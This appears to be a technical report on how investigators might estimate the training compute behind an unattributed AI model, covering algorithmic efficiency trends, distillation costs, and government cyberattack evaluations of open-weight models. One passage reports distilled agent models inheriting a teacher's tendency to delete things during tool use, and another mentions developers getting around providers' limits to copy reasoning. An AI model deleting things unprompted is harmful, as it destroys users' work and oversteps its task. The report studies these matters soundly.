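Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more basic objection to the 2024 paper's equations, which let the quality of methods depend only on the date, as if every laboratory were equally good in any given year. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the fitted equation counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from more data, and its estimate of yearly progress is too low. But a laboratory with better methods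 may be able to beat its rivals with a modest run and stop there, in which case the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulation the true rate was 45% a year, and the fit gave 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second, with a correlation of 0.5 either way.

One piece of evidence suggests that the 2024 paper overestimates how fast training compute falls. Its estimate of progress divides by an exponent, β, which measures how quickly error shrinks as data grow. The paper's fit gave a β of about 0.04, but experiments that hold the methods fixed put it at about 0.37, so the estimated rate of progress might be nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed would fall by about 10% a year instead of by a factor of 2.7.

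Whitfill calls this a first pass, and it is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. From this, the Epoch AI review calculates an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

Later studies address part of the objection. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate k within families that share the same methods, and Mertens and colleagues give each major developer its own term in the equation. The Mertens results support Whitfill's premise, since some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. After accounting for those differences, the study still finds shared progress of about 3.5-fold a year. It seems safe to say that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, but not to be much more precise.

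### Shah's exchange with Scher

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, challenged Scher in the comments on the full post, arguing that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Many people believe their makers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. Shah suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with models like these and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

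Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about this, though he still thought it a large change for effectively one data point, Grok 3. He also complained more generally that the lines gave anything from 1.2 to over 19,000 depending on choices that shouldn't matter much. Scher replied that he put little trust in any particular number, but that even the low end of his results was mostly above the 3 he had believed before.

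Scher and Shah also disagreed about how models missing from the data affect the estimates. Scher thought adding o1 might make one of his lines less steep, while Shah expected that missing models usually make the estimates too low.

Their forecasts were close. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after training on an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and predicted the least training compute of any model scoring 65 a year later. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23, a fall of about 13-fold, with an 80% interval of roughly 4 to 60. Shah expected this fall to overstate real catch-up progress, partly because of tuning to benchmarks and the extra compute that reasoning models use when they run, but he agreed that a 3-fold fall was too low. A central value between 10 and 20 is reasonable for catch-up progress,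 since a critic and a proponent of the method arrived at 13 and 20, and Epoch's reviewer at 10.

### What an investigator may assume

Suppose a known model reached some dangerous capability with 10^26 FLOP, which by the earlier arithmetic takes about 20,000 H100s for 90 days. The table shows how many H100s another developer would need to reach the same capability in a 90-day run one and two years later.

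| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Epoch's and Scher's intervals) | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 (pre-training, 2012–2023) | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 (Epoch's best guess) | 2,000 | 200 |
| 20 (Scher's forecast) | 1,000 | 50 |
| 50 (high end of Epoch's interval) | 400 | 8 |
| 200 (high end of Scher's interval) | 100 | less than 1 |

Which row to use depends on the purpose. An investigator deciding where to look first can use the middle rows and start with organisations that had one or two thousand chips in the first year. Clearing a suspect requires the bottom rows, because an estimate that is too high would clear a guilty party. After one year, an investigator can probably rule out a company that never had more than a few dozen H100s, but after two years they can't rule out anyone with a few servers. The bottom rows may exaggerate the two-year fall, since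 two unusually fast years in a row are unlikely, but an investigator can't count on that.

The estimate also depends on the starting point. If the first model to reach a capability was as wasteful as Grok 3 seems to have been, it used several times more compute than the capability required when it was released. It is safer to start from the known model with that capability that used the least compute. Any single model can also be far off the trend. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, after allowing for size and date. A test score would therefore be weak evidence of how much compute a particular developer used, even if g were known exactly.

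The smallest numbers in the table also depend on the lag formula's assumption that the savings don't vary with the size of the run. Ho, Denain and colleagues had too little data to test that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress so far has mostly favoured large runs. If so, makers with very little compute would have to wait longer than the table suggests.

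## Experiments on whether small training runs get the same savings

Several researchers have trained small models to test the lag formula's assumption that a better method cuts compute by the same fraction in small runs as in large ones. If the assumption holds, a few chips will eventually be enough to reproduce a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP. If small runs save less, developers with little compute will join the list of possible makers later than the formula predicts, or never.

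### The Transformer and the LSTM

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared two designs for language models. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is used in nearly all current language models. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one token at a time. They trained both designs on web text at eight sizes, from 1.6 million weights up to 29 million for the Transformer and 11 million for the LSTM, and spent equal effort on tuning each. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. Training GPT-3 took roughly 300,000 times as much compute as the largest run.

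To reach the same loss, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

The gain grows because the two designs improve at different speeds as they get more compute. Gundlach and colleagues subtract 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the error that no amount of training removes, and fit a power law to the rest:

loss − 1.9 = a ÷ C^α

Here C is the training compute and α is the speed of improvement, about 0.094 for the Transformer. If both designs had the same α, the LSTM would need a fixed multiple of the Transformer's compute at every scale. The LSTM's α is smaller, so the gain grows as a power of compute, k × C^s. The two measured values imply that s is about 0.4, so ten times as much compute makes the gain about 2.6 times as large.

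Refinements to the Transformer since 2017 saved much less compute. Multiplying the separate gains of four of them predicts a 3.4-fold saving, but a Transformer without the four needed only 1.33 times as much compute as one with them, and this ratio hardly changed with scale. A developer who copied all four would therefore save about a quarter of its compute.

The large numbers come from extending the fitted lines. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over the LSTM at 21,400-fold. They attribute a factor of 846 to the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer, and a factor of nearly ten to the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, under which developers increase the number of weights and the amount of training data in equal proportion instead of favouring weights. They calculated the Chinchilla gain but did not test it. A 2026 revision of the paper has somewhat different figures.

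| Training compute | What the gain covers | 2025 version | Revised version | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10^15 FLOP | Modern Transformer over LSTM | 6.3 | 7.9 | measured |
| level of 2017 | Transformer over LSTM | 91 | 77 | extrapolated |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | all improvements, 2012–2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 | extrapolated |
| the same, per year | all improvements, 2012–2023 | 2.23 | 2.1 | extrapolated |

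The yearly figure is somewhat below the roughly threefold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from released models, so a few methods that work better at scale could account for most of the progress they measured.

That conclusion depends on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's reviewer called heroic. An error of 0.1 in s would change the gain at the far end about threefold. In the revised version, one check of the extrapolation gives a gain of 485 to 35,860 instead of 3,360, and another gives 17 to 2.16 million. The LSTM's settings may also have been suboptimal, since few researchers have studied how to scale it, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might change the slope. Among the earlier studies they cite, Droppo and Elibol found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models, but Bansal and colleagues found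 little difference between several designs for machine translation. It is fairly safe to say that the gain grew over the range Gundlach and colleagues tested, but its size at the frontier is a guess.

### Savings that latecomers have already had

Recent models are already Transformers, so nobody who copies one can save compute by giving up the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how much measured efficiency growth depends on the baseline. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token, and give each model more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, because they assume that mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a constant factor of two. Some of the growth that seemed to come from a steady stream of new methods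 therefore came from using the Transformer in larger and larger runs.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calculates how much of the efficiency gain remains if compute stays fixed at 10^18 FLOP. The gain from 2017 to 2025 is 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, so the compute needed halves every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain still comes from the switch to the Transformer. (Gundlach and colleagues mention a gain of about 20-fold at that scale, which is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold gain they measured with a thirtieth of the compute.) Forethought concludes that a legal cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual estimate of a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed suggests. By the same reasoning, the minimum number of chips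 needed to reproduce a known model would stay high for longer.

This reasoning doesn't fit the direct comparisons between models very well. Scher's lines cover models released from 2023 to 2025, when almost every developer used Transformers, so LSTMs didn't inflate the figure. The compute needed still fell 16-fold a year at the median. Some of that fall must come from better data, post-training, distillation, or first runs that used more compute than they needed. Epoch AI's reviewer points out that, at tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not that different. The reviewer thinks better data explains much of the gain.

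### Where small runs may gain more

Filtering training data can help small runs more than large ones. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested models that learn from images paired with text. With little compute, training on a selected tenth of a web collection gave better results than training on all of it. The advantage shrank as compute grew, and beyond 450 million training iterations the unfiltered collection did better. By then the model had seen each selected example about 32 times and presumably had little more to learn from it. A small run ends before it repeats the selected data that often. The crossover depends on how much good data there is, so a bigger collection would postpone it.

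*pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 post on the website of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a newer, relatively small-scale study of language model pre-training from 2019 to 2025, with a new open recipe for each year. It compares the model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with the datasets of the same period. The post attributes most of the progress to data, but adds that it would be naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

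If this is right, a developer with a few dozen chips can get much of the progress of those years by downloading public recipes and large filtered datasets such as UltraFineWeb. Others have already done the filtering, which in some cases includes training a separate classifier to predict which pages will improve a model.

Small training runs may get less of the savings from post-training. Forethought points out that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving practice problems, works only if the model can already solve some of them. A weak model succeeds too rarely to learn much, and several studies found that small models stop improving earlier than large ones. A maker who starts from a strong open-weight model avoids this problem. Nobody has measured how the savings from this kind of training vary with compute.

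### Methods that need scale

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article in Epoch AI's newsletter, sorts innovations into two groups. Compute-independent innovations help at small scale and continue to help as compute grows. Compute-dependent ones help little or even do harm at small scale, and are useful only in large runs. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago sorted the innovations mainly by checking published work for which methods appeared in models of every size and which appeared only in the largest.

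Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is one compute-dependent method. It was of little use in the small models of 2019, which had memory to spare, but became important later. The team also trained a 165-million-weight version of GPT-2 and found that three compute-independent methods together cut training compute about 3.5-fold. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent methods, above all the Transformer, account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain.

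That share depends heavily on the definition. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer already gave a sixfold saving at 10^15 FLOP, a tiny scale, and saved more as compute grew. Josephson's wording would make it compute-independent. Neither group established how large a run has to be before it gets most of the benefit, which is the useful question for an investigator.

Josephson's main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, the weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The run for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s. Josephson credits DeepSeek's methods for the savings, including mixture of experts and a compressed form of attention, and says the most effective ones were compute-dependent. Yet DeepSeek used only about an eleventh of Meta's chip-hours. The scale these methods need is a few thousand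 chips at most, which many companies can rent. That requirement may rule out a maker with ten chips, but it does little to rule out a mid-sized developer.

The savings from mixture of experts probably depend more on scale than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They used a constant twofold saving, but Forethought cites two later studies that found much larger savings, sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20. The studies disagree about the size of the saving, but in both it grows with compute.

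Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run tenfold a year, but cut a 10^25 FLOP run only 6.3-fold and a 10^24 FLOP run fourfold, with the same pattern at smaller scales. Each year's saving shrinks the run, so the next year's saving is smaller. After two years, reproducing a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 320 H100s for 90 days, compared with 200 if the saving had stayed tenfold. After four years it would take about 20 H100s instead of 2. Scale dependence would therefore hardly change the list of possible makers in the first two years, but later it would keep people with one or two chips, and some small companies, off the list.

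*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. Without that compute, a small developer gains nothing from further improvements, however long it waits. The small-scale experiments don't support so strict a limit, since the 165-million-weight model did save compute.

### Inventing a method and copying it

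Developing a method can take much more compute than using it. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which predates his *The Closing Window*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to work out the total compute used to train all the models developed for it. He also recorded the total speed of the hardware.

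The Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. An H100 running at a third of its top speed would do that in under a day. DeepSeek's compressed attention took 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 techniques needed almost no training compute. They perform the same mathematics faster or spread it over more chips, so a short test is enough to show that they work. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware, and testing one way of splitting a model across chips took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

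Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute used to develop an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38) and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop, and the median hardware will be as fast as 1,000 H100s.

Barnett estimates that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have excluded only about half of the 36 innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. Even these estimates overstate the effect, since researchers under a cap could have run smaller experiments or let their machines run for longer. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

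The catalogue covers only experiments that the original papers reported, so it omits failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. It also omits post-training and the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gundlach and colleagues add a reason to think that limits on compute would slow discovery more than Barnett's count suggests. A method whose benefit appears only at scale looks unimpressive in a small test, so a researcher with few chips may drop it. Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described the reverse, methods that look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

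A developer that copies published methods avoids most of this trouble. The reported experiments behind all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which 300 H100s could perform in 90 days, and a copier doesn't have to repeat any of them. Large companies have also published the results of tests at scale, so a copier knows which methods to skip. An investigator therefore can't rule out a company just because it lacked the chips to do this research. The company would have needed only enough chips for the final run and some practice runs.

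Unpublished methods can be evidence of who made a model. A small developer could have found one independently, since about half of Barnett's list was within reach of eight H100s. But if an unclaimed model uses an unpublished design that only a large laboratory could have tested, either its maker is a large laboratory or it got the method from someone who had worked at one. Investigators can look into who left those laboratories and where they went.

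## Distillation: what a student model saves and what it borrows

A latecomer can copy a finished model, not just a published method. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from a stronger one (the teacher). Leading developers do this too, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as a common part of post-training in this year's frontier models. The low price of distillation makes attribution difficult. Small teams have made students that score nearly as well as their teachers on hard mathematics, and have advertised training costs of a few hundred dollars or less.

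### How a student learns

The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the responses, throws out the unsuitable ones, and trains the student to predict the rest one token at a time. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues did this with very few resources in *s1* (2025). They collected 59,029 questions, about half of them from one large set of mathematics problems, and sent each to one of Google's Gemini models, which returned its written reasoning as well as an answer. They then removed failed requests, badly formatted questions and any question that either of two ordinary Alibaba models could solve. That left 24,496 questions, from which they drew most of their final 1,000, favouring long solutions and spreading them across subjects. They kept wrong solutions because they wanted the student to learn how the teacher works through a problem, and their automatic grader accepted only 53.6%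 of the final set.

The richest material for a student is the teacher's output probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, give the example of a sentence about the beginning of a beautiful something, where the teacher gave high probabilities to "day" and "life" and small ones to words such as "future" and "story". Ordinary text shows the student one correct word, while the probabilities also show which other words would nearly have fitted. Training minimises

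loss = −Σ t_i × log(s_i)

where t_i is the teacher's probability for token i and s_i is the student's. A copier needs the teacher's weights for this, or a provider that returns probabilities with its answers.

Most customers of a closed model see only its answers. According to Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today*, developers who also want the written reasoning usually have to get around the provider's restrictions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that distillation strictly means learning from a model's probabilities, but most people now also use the word for learning from its answers or reasoning.

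A student model can gain far more from training on reasoning than on answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 0.76% before training and 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. After training on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 52–55%. The starting score is so low that part of the gain probably came from learning to present an answer in the expected form. Reasoning added much less on MATH, a harder set, where answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11% and reasoning raised it to 12–16%.

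*Beyond the Answer* (2026) trained four small models to answer questions from a benchmark called MuSiQue. All four did better on MuSiQue when they learned from answers alone, but better on a second benchmark, 2Wiki, when they learned from the teacher's reasoning. Hiding a model's reasoning may therefore not stop others from copying a particular skill, though the copied skill will probably be narrower.

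On-policy distillation, a newer method, has the student write the responses and the teacher mark them. For each token, the student's reward is

reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

which is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) adds the condition that the student must already perform adequately, since its own writing is the training material. That writing also costs a good deal. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) it took 86.5–96% of the time of each training step.

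### What the advertised costs leave out

Much of distillation's reputation for needing little compute comes from DistilBERT, which Sanh and colleagues trained with Google's language model BERT as the teacher. DistilBERT has 40% fewer weights than BERT and scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, which is 97% of BERT's 79.5. On one of the nine, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 9 points lower than BERT. Epoch AI's review of algorithmic progress repeats the usual summary that training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used for BERT.

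The 3% figure for DistilBERT's training compute seems to come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later model, rather than with its teacher, BERT. DistilBERT trained on eight V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. Sanh and colleagues give no compute figure for BERT, and the only other run they mention is RoBERTa's, which took 1,024 V100s for a day, or about 24,600 chip-hours. The 720 chip-hours leave out the training of BERT, which supplied both the probabilities DistilBERT learned from and its starting weights, copied from every second layer. With random starting weights, DistilBERT scored 3.69 points lower.

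The cheap reasoning models of 2025 had even smaller final runs. NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, cost under $450 to train in January 2025. The s1 model of Muennighoff and colleagues took 26 minutes to train on 16 H100s, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) prices at a few tens of dollars. Both teams started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model. The table shows how many of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) each model solved.

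| Student | Final run | H100-hours | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 8 H100s for 19 hours | 152 | 5 | 13 | 15 (QwQ-32B-Preview) |
| s1 | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | 7 | 8 | 17 | 18 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |

With 30 problems, a gap of two or three means little, since the two teams tested the same Alibaba model and got scores of 5 and 8. The gains of eight or nine problems are probably real, although s1 solved the last two only because Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop early, which made it continue.

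Neither price includes the Alibaba model, the teacher, or the data. For s1, the data required 59,000 responses from Gemini, most of which the team discarded, and some grading by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NovaSky had another company's model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite its teacher's responses in a tidier format.

The compute figures also leave out failed runs. NovaSky first tried students with 7 and 14 billion weights, which improved only modestly and often produced repetitive text. It then added programming examples to a set of mathematics problems, and the AIME score fell from 13 to 11. Harder examples of both kinds restored it. Muennighoff and colleagues trained on random selections, on the longest solutions and on all 59,000 examples before settling on their 1,000. A larger project, OpenThoughts3, chose its recipe through more than 1,000 controlled experiments, according to *Test-Time Scaling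 in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured how much of the electricity used in distillation goes to running the teacher. They used a teacher with 32 billion weights and students with 1, 7 and 13 billion, all on one H100. Some students learned from the teacher's probabilities, some from its responses, and some from the answers already in the datasets. For the smallest student, training on existing answers took 7.0 kilowatt-hours and distillation took about 17, of which the teacher used about 11. The two larger students also took more energy to distil than to train on existing answers, and they performed worse after distillation. The 13-billion student kept 82–85% of the teacher's quality after distillation and 99% after training on existing answers.

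That last comparison favors the method without a teacher. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote the solutions in one of the three datasets, OpenR1-Math-220k, so those students were also learning from a strong teacher, and the comparison leaves out the electricity it used. Distillation also looks better when several students share the teacher's work. Lambert and Luccioni calculate the break-even number of students as the teacher's energy divided by the energy that each student saves in training. In their measurements, it ranges from two or three to eleven. None of these figures includes the energy used to pre-train the teacher or the students.

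### A ledger for one student

Alongside R1, its open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek released several Qwen2.5 models that it had trained as students on R1's output. That output came to 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. The largest of these students has 32 billion weights.

At 6 FLOP per weight per token, one pass through the 4 billion tokens of data takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Generating a token takes about a third as much per weight, and R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so generating the examples took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the training of R1 at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. There is no comparable published figure for the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, but Scher's figure of 8.6 × 10^24 for the 72-billion version implies about 3.8 × 10^24 if Alibaba trained both on the same amount of text. As in the earlier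 tables, the last column is based on a 90-day run at a third of top speed.

| Item | FLOP | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 8 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| Writing the examples with R1 | 3 × 10^20 | 0.06 |
| Pre-training the Qwen model | about 4 × 10^24 | about 750 |
| Training R1 | 4 × 10^24 | about 750 |

The student's final run is about one ten-thousandth of the total. Eight H100s could do it in under two days. The run probably took several times longer, because developers often pass through the data more than once and small fine-tuning jobs use chips inefficiently. Discarded examples would also raise the figure in the second row, but both corrections are tiny compared with the figures in the last two rows.

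Only the search for a good recipe could add much compute. A thousand experiments, each as large as this final run, would take 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which about 150 H100s could perform in 90 days. Real experiments are usually smaller, and a developer who uses a published recipe doesn't need to run any.

It would be unfair to count all of R1's training compute toward one student, since R1 also serves millions of other requests and would have existed anyway. An accountant would divide that compute among all of R1's uses, but an investigator has to record the student's compute and R1's separately, because a developer with eight chips could have made this student, but only after others had used 8 × 10^24 FLOP on R1.

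### What a record of the student's run shows

If investigators found the cloud bill for those two days, it would show who rented the chips and when, and perhaps that the job was fine-tuning. That would be good evidence against the copier, but it would not identify R1, which DeepSeek had trained earlier on its own chips, or the Qwen model, which Alibaba trained.

Estimating the student's training compute from its capability gives a worse result. Its test scores suggest a model that took roughly 10^24 FLOP to train, so investigators would look for companies with a few hundred H100s and clear anyone who had only eight, including the real maker. Alibaba and DeepSeek would stay on the list. Investigators therefore need to check whether the unclaimed model was derived from a published one before they use its capability to estimate how many chips its maker had.

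*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a method for tracing steps in a distilled model's response to its teacher. The method runs the response through the distilled model, the teacher and the student as it was before distillation. If the teacher gives a step a much higher probability than the original student does, the step probably came from the teacher. Such steps appeared even in responses to problems unlike the training data. The method needs the suspected teacher's probabilities, so it suits open-weight teachers best.

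Students can also pick up a teacher's bad habits. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students that carry out tasks with software tools picked up their teacher's strong tendency to delete things. Students with 8 billion weights deleted things 35.5% of the time, against 1.2% in the comparison models, though individual training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. An unusual habit could point to a teacher, but because runs vary this much, the lack of that habit doesn't rule the teacher out. A provider might be able to tell from its logs who queried a closed model, but there are no such logs if the copier ran an open-weight teacher on its own chips.

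### Which abilities carry over

Epoch AI compares R1 with four of its student models on MATH, AIME and GPQA. MATH and AIME are mathematics tests, and AIME is much harder. GPQA consists of doctoral-level science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
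| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, but on GPQA it scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's "mini" models similarly often do worse than the full versions on tasks that depend on remembering facts. So a dangerous skill that consists mostly of a method, such as a way of searching code for flaws, is probably easier to copy into a small model than one that needs a lot of specialised knowledge.

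The compute savings depend on the same distinction. Epoch AI estimates that without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pre-training compute to match the R1 students on GPQA, and orders of magnitude more to match them on MATH. For a broad set of abilities, the newsletter's guess is a several-fold saving, but less than tenfold. That guess is based partly on Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training recipe. Scher's catch-up rates already include distilled models, so an investigator shouldn't subtract this saving again.

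Some skills spread beyond the tasks the student trained on. *ActionOPD* (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion weights to match a teacher's choice of next action, then tested them on four benchmarks excluded from training. Their average scores rose by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points. The gain was modest, but training lasted only 100 steps.

*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) copied a closed model's ability at long tasks without access to its weights. While practising, the student could ask the closed model for advice, and training then taught it to succeed without the advice. It completed 59.8% of tasks on its own, against 55.4% for a version that imitated the advised responses and 47.5% for one that had the advice but no distillation. Scores also rose on two outside benchmarks, including one for software repair. Hiding a model's probabilities therefore doesn't prevent the more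 effective kinds of distillation.

The strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers and students and found that models with 671 and 235 billion weights often taught less well than one with 32 billion. A very weak student gained little from R1, possibly because it could not follow the reasoning. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work with similar results. *ActionOPD* found that the stronger of two teachers produced better students at both student sizes, but those students copied decisions rather than long written solutions, and two teachers are too few to settle the matter. Nathan Lambert reports that the teams behind the best open reasoning datasets have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers. Investigators looking for the source of a copied capability should consider mid-sized open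 models as well as the leading closed ones.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

People cite Sky-T1 as a student model that beat its teacher. It scored 56.8% on GPQA, against the teacher's 52.5%, and was about a point ahead on the hardest programming problems, but it scored lower on mathematics. The GPQA difference is about eight questions out of 198, and Muennighoff and colleagues list 54.5% for the same teacher. NovaSky removed the teacher's wrong answers from the training data, which could in principle lift a student slightly above its teacher, but these scores don't show that this happened.

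A student can also learn from several teachers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model whose developers trained seven specialists, then trained one student on feedback from all of them, with each specialist evaluating the student's outputs in its own field. Such a student may be better overall than any single teacher, but this approach saves less compute because the developers also have to train the specialists.

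A student model surpasses its teacher more convincingly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Nathan Lambert thinks distillation mainly gives this stage a good starting point. In his view, copied reasoning helps a developer enter a new field, but the developer must still do a great deal of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning before its model rivals the best open ones. He expects distillation to matter less as the reinforcement learning stage grows. If he is right, a developer that wants a strong general model will need many chips of its own, and compute records will again be able to show whether it had them. The records won't help with a developer that wants only one skill and accepts a model slightly weaker than its teacher.

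Distillation also can't produce the first model with a new capability. In an example from Epoch AI's review, if the largest existing run took 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets others match its ability with less compute, but doesn't let anyone surpass it with another 10^25. Someone has to train the teacher first, usually in a run large enough to leave records. The student's date therefore limits the possible teachers to models that existed by then, and only a few developers have made the strongest of those.

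How much this helps depends on who can access the teacher. Epoch AI notes that leading developers could restrict their most powerful models to internal use or selected customers, which would make them hard to copy and leave few suspects if a copy appeared. If the maker publishes the weights, anyone can train students from the teacher for years afterwards, even if large training runs are later limited.

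## Dangerous capabilities measured in cheaper and openly released models

Open-weight models provide the best public evidence on whether smaller training runs already produce dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can give them the same tests as closed models, and outsiders can often estimate their training compute. Most of the public testing concerns cyberattacks.

### Cyberattack tests

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with closed models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the two open-weight models performed like the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

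AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, which ranged in difficulty from novice level to work that needs ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

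The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was released. The headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore understates how far V4-Pro lags on this test.

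AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and it can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full capabilities, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got almost the same result with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, and its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

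Matching Opus 4.6 was less impressive by July than it would have been in February, because in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever observed. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

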